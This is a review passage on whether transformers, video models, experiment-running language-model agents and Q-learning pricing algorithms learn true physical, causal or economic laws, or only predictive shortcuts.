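*From Kepler to Newton*, published in February 2026, argues that the orbit transformer failed for reasons that have little to do with prediction itself. The first reason concerns the bins. The network represents each bin with an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that start out random. At first, the embedding for bin 3,500 is no closer to the one for bin 3,501 than to the one for bin 12, so the network has to learn from the data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours.

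Vafa and colleagues had published their trained network, so the researchers could check how well it had learned to represent position. The direction in the embeddings that best matched the true coordinate had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. On this internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that cannot represent distance accurately will have difficulty computing a force that depends on $1/r^2$. The researchers acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a nonlinear form, which their method would miss.

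To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens. The map's error followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

With twice as many bins, an equally good map therefore requires about $2^{1.33/1.15} \approx 2.2$ times as much data. With 7,000 bins, progress slowed at larger amounts of data, and using fewer bins helped much more than enlarging the embeddings.

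A more direct solution is to give the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. *From Kepler to Newton* explains that small errors in continuous coordinates accumulate as the network builds on its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than the best choice of bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, as in Vafa and colleagues' experiments.

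Better predictions still did not produce Newton's law. For that, the researchers had to limit how much of the past the network could see. If $\vec r_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration that the force causes, then approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The last two positions give the velocity, and the force supplies the rest. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something like $\vec a_t$. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past and follow the curve. Linear probes gave results that match this reasoning:

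| Past positions the network sees | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer history also made better predictions, as expected when positions contain errors. If the two latest positions have independent errors of size $\sigma$, the term $2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}$ has an error of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sigma \approx 2.2\sigma$, while fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out most of the errors. Choosing between these two networks by accuracy would therefore favor the one that represents the force less precisely.

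These results show that small design choices can determine which physical quantities a transformer computes, but the test was easier than Vafa and colleagues' original, in which the transformer also had to infer the masses. Here, every planet orbited a fixed star whose mass was always the same, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as an input. Even if the force can be read from the network, the network may not use it in a new task.

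Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but gave the network hints about physics. They trained transformers of the original size on 100,000 orbits. In one version, the network was also trained to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced its average forecast error from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although it did not use the angular momentum output when forecasting. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied greatly across the three runs of the plain network.

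A model can become better at forecasting orbits while becoming worse at conserving angular momentum. Christou and colleagues switched to positions relative to the star, then added a component that calculates the bodies' positions and motions relative to one another. The component cut the forecast error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU², but the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted more than before.

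They also repeated the force test, with 25 labelled points on each of 16 orbits. They scored each predicted direction by its cosine with the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain transformer averaged 0.34. A version that used relative positions and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of each body changes over time averaged 0.54, equivalent to a constant error of about 57 degrees. This version also scored higher than the plain transformer on more elongated orbits and around stars of twice the mass. The force always points straight at the star, however, so even this network had not learned the easiest part of Newton's law. The result comes from a single training run.

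### Is an ellipse a shortcut?

An agent that has learned to go right in CoinRun fails at the task it was trained for when the coin is moved. But testing on larger or more elongated orbits will not show that the network's ellipse-fitting rule is false, because a lone planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse both inside and outside the training range.

The data that Vafa and colleagues used make the point even more sharply. Newton's law implies the orbits, but to calculate positions their program solved Kepler's equation,

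$$M = E - e\sin E,$$

where $M$ increases steadily with time, $e$ describes how elongated the ellipse is, and $E$ is an angle that fixes the planet's place on it. No force appears in this equation. If the generating process is simply the program that produces the observations, a network that learned ellipses and their timing would have learned it.

Ellipses fail when the question changes. They do not by themselves give the force on a planet, and they no longer describe its path if a third body pulls on it. Another example is a planet that gets a sudden push. Suppose it is moving at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1, in units where the star's $GM$ is also 1, and the push raises its speed to 1.2. Newton's law puts it on a new ellipse with

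$$e = \frac{rv^2}{GM}-1 = 0.44,$$

which takes it out to a distance of $1.44/0.56 \approx 2.57$. This is an ordinary orbit by the standards of the training data in *From Kepler to Newton*. A network that sees two positions would have the new velocity after a single step. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would go on mixing in points from the old circle.

Whether the ellipse rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended law. The rule is a correct solution if the designer wanted forecasts for undisturbed planets, and the better one when positions are noisy. It is a shortcut if the designer wanted a law to reuse for forces, pushes and third bodies, and testing on ordinary orbits will not reveal this. The original transformer may have met neither standard. *From Kepler to Newton* found clean ellipses in its own networks, which used continuous coordinates, but the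 original transformer's internal map was poor, so it is doubtful that it had even a precise version of Kepler's rule.

### Balls that change speed

In these experiments, the model receives the planets' coordinates, whereas a video model has to find the objects as well as the law. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, generated videos of coloured shapes in two dimensions and trained video models on them from scratch, using a separate, already trained component to compress the images. The simplest videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The model received three frames, enough to work out the velocity, and generated the rest.

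Trained on 3 million videos of steady motion, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 for balls with sizes and speeds within the training range. Measuring speed from a video itself introduced an error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. Using 100 times as much data or a model 14 times as large did not reliably reduce the error outside the range.

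The failures suggested that the models were copying the most similar training videos. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls, it made slow balls speed up. When they added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. They also tested objects that combined features from different training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, for instance, a model turned a red square into a ball. The models followed colour over shape in all 1,400 such tests, and overall they prioritised colour, then size, velocity and shape. Brown and Young's maze agents usually followed shape more than colour, so neither preference is a general property of neural networks.

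More varied training data did help models handle new combinations of familiar objects. In a harder simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible groups. When the model had trained on 6 groups, people judged 67% of its videos of unseen groups physically wrong, compared with 10% when it had trained on 60. Models also handled collisions at new speeds if those speeds lay between ones in the training data. Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not lead video models to physical laws. That was a reasonable conclusion about models trained from scratch on narrow data, but later work with pre-trained models complicates it.

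### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took six video models that had already trained on large collections of video and adapted them to a narrow task. A lamp hangs from a ceiling, an earthquake shakes the ceiling, and the model has to show how the lamp swings. Training used 5,206 simulated videos and rewarded only the match between generated and true video. The lamp's angle $\theta$ obeys

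$$\ddot\theta = -\,\omega_n^2\sin\theta \;-\; \frac{\ddot u\cos\theta}{L} \;-\; 2\zeta\omega_n\dot\theta,$$

where $u$ is the position of the ceiling, $L$ is the effective length of the pendulum, $\omega_n$ sets its natural rhythm and $\zeta$ is the small amount of damping.

An overall error score would mostly reflect small swings, for which a much simpler equation works nearly as well. Li and colleagues therefore tested three parts of the law separately. The lamp should swing most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. It should stay on a circle, so that it rises at both ends of a swing. And large swings should take longer than small ones, because gravity pulls a pendulum back less strongly than in proportion to its angle. For a largest angle of $\theta_0$ (in radians), the time for one swing is

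$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right),$$

where $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees.

All six models reproduced the resonance, and five kept the lamp on its circular path. After seeing two seconds of a true swing, the same five also slowed large swings by roughly the right amount, though this effect made up only 0.74% of the squared movement in training. The slowing was almost as strong when the two seconds showed a false swing whose timing ignored its size, so the models were not just continuing the rhythm they had been shown. Large angles were rare in training but not absent, so this was more a test of a weakly represented law than of an entirely new situation.

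The results changed when the models were given a still image instead of those two seconds. Hunyuan, one of the six models, left a lamp held at 60 degrees hanging motionless in the air. Only Wan reproduced the slower large swings, and only in three of four random samples. A still image shows the lamp's position but not its velocity, so the model has to infer that the lamp is starting from rest. Hunyuan had learned how a pendulum moves but failed to infer its starting state. Kang and colleagues gave their models three frames, enough to determine the velocity, so this problem does not by itself explain their results. But Hunyuan's failure shows that one physically absurd video is weak evidence that a model lacks the law.

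Li and colleagues also found that the models could have taken a shortcut. Each model received the pendulum's length as a number along with an image of the lamp, and in training the two always agreed. The researchers then tested the models with numbers that did not match the image. Switching from the number for a short pendulum to the number for a long one should have changed the rhythm by 17%, but it changed Wan's by a fraction of 1%. All six models based the rhythm mainly on the image.

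They then tested lengths outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. If the models had been copying the nearest training videos, a 1.76-metre pendulum should have swung like a 1.51-metre one. For three of the models, the rhythm corresponded to a length beyond the training range in every test, and Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%. This is direct evidence against such copying in these three models. Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing with about the right rhythm.

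The best evidence that a model can predict more accurately yet learn a less general rule comes from two comparison models that had no general video training. They learned from the same lamp videos as Wan and predicted them with about half its error. Yet they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When a scene contained three lamps, they merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. Kang and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although the tasks differ in other ways.

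Prediction error can also rise without the model losing the law. In a version of Wan that handled three systems, removing some small components made the error for the lamp 4.5 times as large but left all three parts of the law intact. For a block that rocks on a shaking floor, starting each step from the true motion reduced the error, but the block still lost less than half as much speed as it should have each time it struck the floor. Li and colleagues suggest that these impacts are hard to learn because they are brief.

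### Asking for the Moon's gravity

The lamp always hung in Earth's gravity. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the gravity, friction or starting speed in simulated scenes of household objects and gave video models the new value in words. In one scene, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf if the book is moving fast enough. Otherwise, the can stays on the table.

The researchers estimate the gravity in a generated video by simulating the same scene with many gravity values and picking the one whose motion fits best. Everything else must stay fixed, because different causes can produce the same motion. For example, a sliding object decelerates at $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the video unchanged. On ground-truth simulated videos, the method recovered gravity with a typical error of 3.6%.

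Ten models produced 4,000 videos. The lowest typical error of any model was 74% for gravity, 69% for friction and 54% for speed. These figures use only the tenth of each scene's videos that allowed the best estimates, and they count a video that the method could not measure as a 100% error. They therefore combine wrong physics with motion too slight or confused to measure. More tellingly, the recovered gravity hardly rose or fell with the requested gravity. MiniMax-H3, the model with the lowest gravity error, once responded to a prompt for the Moon's gravity (1.62 m/s²) with motion that fitted 11.8 m/s², somewhat more than the Earth's.

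*PhysResponse* also used a stricter test, which paired scenes on either side of a turning point and counted a success only if both outcomes were right. A model that always tips the can onto the shelf is right for the fast book and wrong for the slow one, so it gets half the single cases right without responding to speed. With detailed prompts, MiniMax-H3 scored 70% on single cases near turning points but 19% on pairs. If its successes on the two sides were independent, it would have got about half the pairs right, so it probably often showed the same outcome in both videos. The best model on pairs scored 42%. PhysRVG, a model with extra training in physics, scored 50% on single cases and 0% on pairs.

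Videos with the correct outcome often had incorrect physics. Of 2,385 videos that the researchers checked for both, 929 showed the right event with a large error in gravity, and 48 showed the wrong event with a small error in gravity. Image similarity was even less informative, since a video that only repeated the first frame scored better than every model on a standard similarity measure.

A likely cause is that ordinary video almost never varies gravity. The rules "things fall as they do on Earth" and "things fall according to the value of $g$" therefore make the same predictions for nearly all of it, just as the number and the image agreed for the lamp. If so, the remedy is to train on cases where the two rules predict different outcomes. The researchers fine-tuned one model on simulated videos in which gravity, friction and speed varied, and gave it a component that reads the numbers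 in the prompt. On four new kinds of interaction, its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on which of two versions was tested, and its speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. However, the new interactions used familiar objects and familiar ranges of gravity, and one version became worse at some of the event tests, including the one that required both outcomes to be right.

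## Can agents that run their own experiments find hidden or altered laws?

If a language model names the inverse-square law after seeing a few orbits, it may have inferred the law from the orbits or recalled it from training. Tests that use real laws can't distinguish the two, because those laws appear many times in its training data. Researchers who want to test discovery therefore create worlds whose laws are in no textbook, either by altering real physics or by generating random rules for every test. The agents in these tests can also choose what to observe next, so if two laws fit everything an agent has seen so far, it can run an experiment where the two laws predict different results.

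The orbit transformers learned from their synthetic world by changing their weights, whereas these agents are language models that were trained before the test. They read the results of their experiments and write down a hypothesis. The tests measure how well a trained model infers a law within one episode, but they don't show which goal it learned in training. An agent that submits a wrong law after two of its sixteen rounds may have misjudged the evidence, or training may have taught it to finish quickly, and its score is the same in both cases.

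### Worlds with invented physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduces 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one, attraction weakens exponentially with distance. In another, it periodically turns into repulsion, and in a third, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. An agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. It typically chooses where to release particles, how fast they move and when to measure them, and it receives their positions with 5% noise. It can also have a program fit the constants in a law it proposes. At the end, it submits the law as code, with an explanation in words.

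The code and the explanation get separate scores because a flexible formula can reproduce the particles' paths without identifying what causes them. An agent passes a world only if its code predicts new paths with an error below 10% of their variance and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by people.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the eleven models in the original comparison. It passed 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 21.7% in a single attempt and 36.4% at least once in five. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the constants. Other models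 have since overtaken both, so current models can do at least this well.

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) compiles results for 13 models on the 11 public worlds. In 47 combinations of model and world, the model's predictions were accurate when averaged over five attempts, but in 34 of these its explanation fell short.

However, 15 of the 34 come from two worlds with a faulty rubric. The designers derived the force in these worlds from an unusual "fractional" equation, and full marks require naming it. But the force is simply

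$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{\,3-2\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant of the world, so an ordinary power law predicts exactly the same motion in every possible experiment. In the world with $\alpha = 0.5$, the force is inverse-square. One model, Qwen3.5, said so and predicted the paths almost perfectly, but it got 5 out of 10 for its explanation because it had not mentioned the fractional equation. Without these two worlds, the explanation fell short in 19 of 32 cases. Accurate predictions therefore still came with an inadequate explanation more often than not.

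An agent can also find the right law but score poorly when its code is tested. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of five GPT-5.5 runs found the right law, but their code failed when a test particle flew straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite.

Agents sometimes failed because of the experiments they chose. In the world with the reversing force, two attempts by Opus 4.7 differed only in their random seed. In one, the agent measured over long periods, saw the velocities oscillate and submitted the correct law after four rounds. In the other, it measured over shorter and shorter periods, during which the force hardly changes. It grew confident in a $1/r$ attraction that stays constant over time and submitted that after five rounds.

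Neither leading model proposed the ten invisible particles in any run. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

### Exploring without a question

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LongChang, a benchmark in which the agent, unlike those in DiscoverPhysics, is not told that there is a law to find. The agent is in a simulated room with balls, boxes and coloured floor tiles, and is told to explore freely and report what it learns. It has up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects or to build instruments such as a pendulum.

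Fourteen of the fifteen scenes each change one law, such as making heavier objects fall more slowly. The other scene has normal physics. A report counts as a discovery if it states the whole law, including when it applies, and if experiments support everything it claims. A language model judges both criteria.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other eleven models made none. Of Astra's reports, 97.6% had adequate evidence, but only 19.0% stated the full law. Claude Opus 5 stated the full law in 16.7% of its runs but never had adequate evidence for all its claims. With so few runs (three per scene), small differences between conditions mean little.

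The clearest example of an agent noticing an anomaly but not investigating it comes from a scene in which a steady force drives a red ball north. Pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball when the red one started to move by itself. It postponed its planned collision test, timed the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball would also reset it, and found the law. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its planned tests. It ended every run early, after about 11 turns on average.

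Yang and colleagues describe such cases without counting them, so we don't know how common they were. Astra also left questions open. In one scene, it showed that two red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. In a scene that combined two altered laws, it recorded that the red ball drifted and the green one moved now and then, but it did not find the timing rule behind either motion.

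Lack of time does not explain this, because Astra still stopped after about 41 turns and made no more discoveries when it had 500 turns instead of 100. Telling it that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue for each scene, raised its discovery rate to 28.6%. Even then it usually missed some of the law, so failing to ask the right question is only part of the problem. Being able to build instruments also seemed to help, since its discovery rate without them was 4.8%.

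When Astra had two rules in mind, it could design a good test to tell them apart. In another scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls could have been swapping colours, or each could have been flipping between red and blue at every collision. Astra made two red balls collide, since they would stay red if they were swapping and both turn blue if they were flipping. They stayed red, which fit the swapping rule.

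Even in the room with normal physics, agents sometimes reported laws that weren't there. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room, either for claiming a false anomaly or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. For instance, DeepSeek Flash concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after equal pushes. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

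### A right prediction with a wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws new causal rules at random for every episode so that the agent can't rely on recall. The rules form a *structural causal model*, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each variable. Two crystals share a hidden model. The agent reads some earlier measurements, changes properties of the first crystal one at a time, and watches how the crystal's other properties and resonance frequency respond. It must then predict the second crystal's frequency from that crystal's other properties.

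The agent also has to state the graph. Its $F_1$ score for the graph combines the share of its arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it found, and a perfect graph scores 1. The table shows how GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did in models with six variables.

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Average $F_1$ for the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
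| Observations and experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

The researchers don't report how many episodes combined a right prediction with a wrong graph, but the averages imply a minimum. A perfect graph scores 1 and no graph scores below 0, so if 0.47 is the average over episodes, at most 47% of the graphs can have been perfect. With observations only, at least $92 - 47 = 45\%$ of episodes must have had a right prediction and a wrong graph.

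This is possible because the agent sees every property of the second crystal except its frequency. It needs only the equation for frequency, and it can fit that equation without knowing whether temperature affects conductivity or the reverse. The causal directions among the other properties would matter if the agent had to predict how heating the crystal would change its frequency, because heating might also change the conductivity.

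An agent can also recover the arrows in a graph but get the numbers wrong. When the researchers kept the same four-variable graphs but made the equations quadratic, the accuracy of the smaller model, GPT-5-mini, fell from 48% to 24%, although it recovered the arrows about as well as before.

In another test, GPT-5-mini received a ready-made series of informative experiments instead of choosing its own. Its accuracy on the four-variable models rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. It apparently used the experiments as extra data for fitting the frequency equation.

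Agents typically left about half of their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. Those that failed often submitted a hypothesis that contradicted measurements they had already made. Having GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against its own data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

### What regression and intervention conclude

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 kinds of puzzle for agents that run experiments. One kind has a hidden causal graph in which an unseen common cause can make a correlation misleading.

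Suppose humidity affects the growth of plants only through pressure. Pressure is always twice the humidity, and growth is half the pressure, plus 20 if the plant is in a warm spot. Warm spots also tend to be more humid, and the agent can't see which spots are warm. Four equally common situations occur naturally:

| Warm spot (hidden) | Humidity | Pressure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | 80 | 40 |
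| No | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Yes | 60 | 120 | 80 |

Average growth is 40 at a humidity of 40, 60 at 50, and 80 at 60. A regression therefore gives a slope of 2 units of growth per unit of humidity. No rule that uses humidity alone predicts the growth of undisturbed plants better.

Now the agent sets the humidity itself. At 40, the four plants grow by 40, 40, 60 and 60, an average of 50. At 60, they grow by 60, 60, 80 and 80, an average of 70. The effect of humidity is

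$$\frac{70-50}{60-40} = 1,$$

half of what the regression suggested. The rest of the correlation came from the warm spots.

In a second experiment, the agent can hold pressure at 100 and change only the humidity. Average growth stays at 60, so humidity affects growth only through pressure. The regression could not have found this because pressure and humidity always rise and fall together in the natural data.

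Lorup tries to make sure that such shortcuts rarely succeed. Before accepting a difficulty level, he runs several scripted strategies on 64 trial puzzles. A solver that reasons exactly from the available evidence must succeed on at least 75% of them. The best strategy that skips the reasoning may succeed on at most 25%, and each known shortcut on at most 35%. As with any behavioural test, this protects only against shortcuts that someone has thought of.

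The strongest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all 45 standard puzzles it tried from the main group. It solved 71 of 84 harder ones, compared with 79 for the scripted solver. Its main weakness was puzzles with eight or more linked stages, where it solved 8 of 14 and the solver solved 13. In trials of even longer puzzles, it failed mostly because earlier results had dropped out of view and it had not written them down in enough detail. Low scores on long puzzles may therefore reflect poor note-taking more than poor causal reasoning.

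Lorup also trained a small model with 9 billion parameters on the puzzles, mainly by fine-tuning it on its own successful episodes. The model's success rate on the causal puzzles barely changed, from 11% to 14%, but it answered many more questions about joint effects without running an intervention, going from 5 of 23 before training to 19 of 24 afterwards.

Selecting episodes by their answers had rewarded the shortcut whenever it happened to give an acceptable answer. Estimates from observation alone were close enough to count as correct in 7% to 16% of trial puzzles, about as often as the model succeeded by any method. In the plant example, if warm spots added 1 unit of growth instead of 20, regression would estimate the effect as 1.05, and a checker that allowed a 10% error would accept it. Lorup could see the change because the environment records every experiment. He recommends counting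 an episode as a success in training only if the model also ran the relevant experiment.

### Curing an organism without finding the fault

An agent can also choose an action that works while being wrong about why it works. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tests this with artificial organisms that each have 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits. The genes have invented names, and the agent can't see which genes affect which. Each sick organism has one planted fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. It then has to name the fault before proposing a treatment that restores the healthy traits.

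Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cured all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35%. All seven language models were better at curing than at diagnosing, though for the weakest ones the difference was within the margin of error. An agent can cure an organism without the right diagnosis by intervening downstream of the fault. For example, if a gene stuck at high activity overstimulates a second gene, and the second gene causes the symptom, blocking the second gene cures the organism but leaves the fault in place.

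Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and every experiment, including those the agents never ran, which let them rule out several explanations for the wrong diagnoses. Of the 60 organisms in the full study, 53 had a fault that the available experiments could identify. A given model's diagnoses were also no more accurate when it ran more experiments.

Experiments that would distinguish the true fault from a rival made up 24.1% of the agents' choices, only slightly more than the 19.2% for random selection. But agents ran so many experiments that in 91% of the relevant sessions they saw at least one distinguishing result before giving a diagnosis. Even in those sessions, only 30% of the diagnoses were right. In one session, three experiments in a row favoured the true fault over gene G008. After 14 more experiments, the agent wrongly diagnosed G008 as the fault, but it still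 went on to cure the organism.

The agent diagnosed the fault correctly 71% of the time when it had both raised and lowered the faulty gene's activity, and 4% of the time when it had changed it in only one direction. An agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so this difference does not show that testing in both directions causes success.

To find where the reasoning fails, the researchers gave the models complete records of earlier sessions and asked which of two faults was the true one. The models chose correctly in 88% to 100% of cases when the record included the result that each fault would produce in each experiment, but in 51% to 74% when they had to work out those results themselves. They could find and interpret the decisive experiment, but had trouble predicting what each fault would do in it. GPT-6 Astra correctly predicted what two red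 balls would do under each colour rule, but two balls are much easier to reason through than a network of 20 genes.

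## What do simulated markets with known solutions show about pricing and trading agents?

Traders in a market may change their behaviour in response to an agent's actions, whereas the genes in a simulated organism follow the same rules however an agent experiments on them. If several traders are learning at once, the law each has to learn includes the others' behaviour, so it keeps changing. Good results are also hard to interpret. Two shops may both charge high prices because each has learned that a price cut would start a price war, or because neither has learned that a price cut would be profitable.

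The designer of a simulated market knows its competitive and monopoly prices, which an economist studying a real market has to estimate. If the agents trade an asset, the designer also sets its fundamental value (what it will eventually pay out) and can sometimes derive the best possible trading rule.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing algorithms compete in simulated markets. In the main version, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, over and over again. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

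$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and earns $(p_i-c)\,q_i$. Here $a_i = 2$ is the quality of its product, $a_0 = 0$ is the appeal of buying nothing, $c = 1$ is the cost of each unit, and $\mu = 0.25$ describes how different the two products seem to buyers.

In the competitive outcome, neither firm can gain in a single period by changing only its own price. Setting the derivative of a firm's profit to zero gives $p-c=\mu/(1-q)$, which holds at a price of about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would maximize their joint profit, which gives $p-c=\mu/(1-2q)$ and a price of about 1.925.

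The *collusion index* measures where the average price $\bar p$ lies between the two. For an average of 1.775,

$$\frac{\bar p-p_{\text{comp}}}{p_{\text{mon}}-p_{\text{comp}}}=\frac{1.775-1.473}{1.925-1.473}\approx 0.67.$$

Calvano and colleagues' own measure does the same calculation with profits, and the result can be quite different. At a price of 1.775, each firm earns 0.322 per period, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The firms therefore get 87% of the extra profit available from collusion with only 67% of the price increase, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

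### How the algorithms set prices

The algorithms use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each firm can choose from 15 prices and remembers only the two prices charged in the previous period, so there are $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible states. For every state $s$ and every price $a$, the firm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of its current and future profit, or 3,375 estimates in all. After charging $a$, earning $\pi$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates one of them:

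$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15, and the discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95 makes later profits count for less. If the old estimate was 5, the firm earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the next state is 6, the new estimate is $0.85\times5+0.15\times(0.3+0.95\times6)=5.15$. The firm usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on.

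Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy if a single learner explores enough in an unchanging world. The guarantee doesn't hold for two learners in the same world, because each one changes the other's world as it learns.

Calvano and colleagues found that their simulated firms typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level, without communicating. The effect weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, which they interpreted as punishment, and both firms gradually returned to their old prices.

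This interpretation matters because they count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. They point out that in 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found Q-learning firms restricting output, which raises prices, even when the firms had no memory and cared only about the current period. Such firms cannot punish anyone, so they may have failed to learn the best strategy.

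### A price war after a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of firms in the same market and then switched off their learning and exploration. The average collusion index was 0.668. A forced price cut had the effect Calvano and colleagues had described: the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both firms returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 periods on average.

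But raising one firm's price to the monopoly level produced much the same response. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and the old prices then returned. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. The response is odd for a punishment, since a firm that charges more gives its rival extra customers. It could still be punishment, because a rule that responds to every departure from the agreed price can deter price cuts.

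The audit found a simpler reason for the return to the old prices. Once both firms are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so any starting point must eventually lead to a fixed price or a repeating cycle, called an *attractor*. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of firms, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so these firms would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. This is partly an effect of training, since pairs of randomly filled tables had 3.4 attractors on average. But the random pairs still returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained pairs.

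A single attractor is also compatible with real deterrence, as a market with only two prices can show. Suppose both firms follow the rule "charge 1.775 if we both charged the same price last time, and 1.473 otherwise". The demand formula gives these profits:

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.775 | 1.775 | 0.322 |
| 1.473 | 1.775 | 0.333 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| 1.775 | 1.473 | 0.163 |

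From every state, the firms return to a price of 1.775 within two periods, so there is one attractor. Undercutting earns a firm an extra 0.011 now but loses it 0.099 in the next period, when both firms charge the low price. Undercutting whenever the rival charges 1.775 is no better, because profits then alternate between 0.333 and 0.223, and no other plan beats the rule either. The price war therefore makes undercutting unprofitable even though the firms always return to the high price. To find out whether the trained firms had learned anything similar, the audit had to test more than whether they returned to their old prices.

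### Do the firms carry a strategy with them?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next matched firms that had trained with different partners, still with learning off. The collusion index fell by about 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, across 2,000 random matchings. Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop with 20 possible prices.

Re-pairing tests whether a firm's strategy works with new partners or only with the one it trained with. Two firms from different markets that both followed the two-price rule above would cooperate immediately. But firms with real punishment strategies could still fail the test if they had learned different conventions. If one firm's high price was 1.775 and the other's was 1.70, each would treat the other's normal price as a violation, and they would have a price war every second period. The audit partly addresses this by matching firms from pairs that had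 settled on the same price. The index for these new pairs was just as low, at 0.138. The firms may still have differed in how they expected a price war to proceed, so the collapse is better evidence that they lacked a general strategy than that they didn't use punishment within their original pairs.

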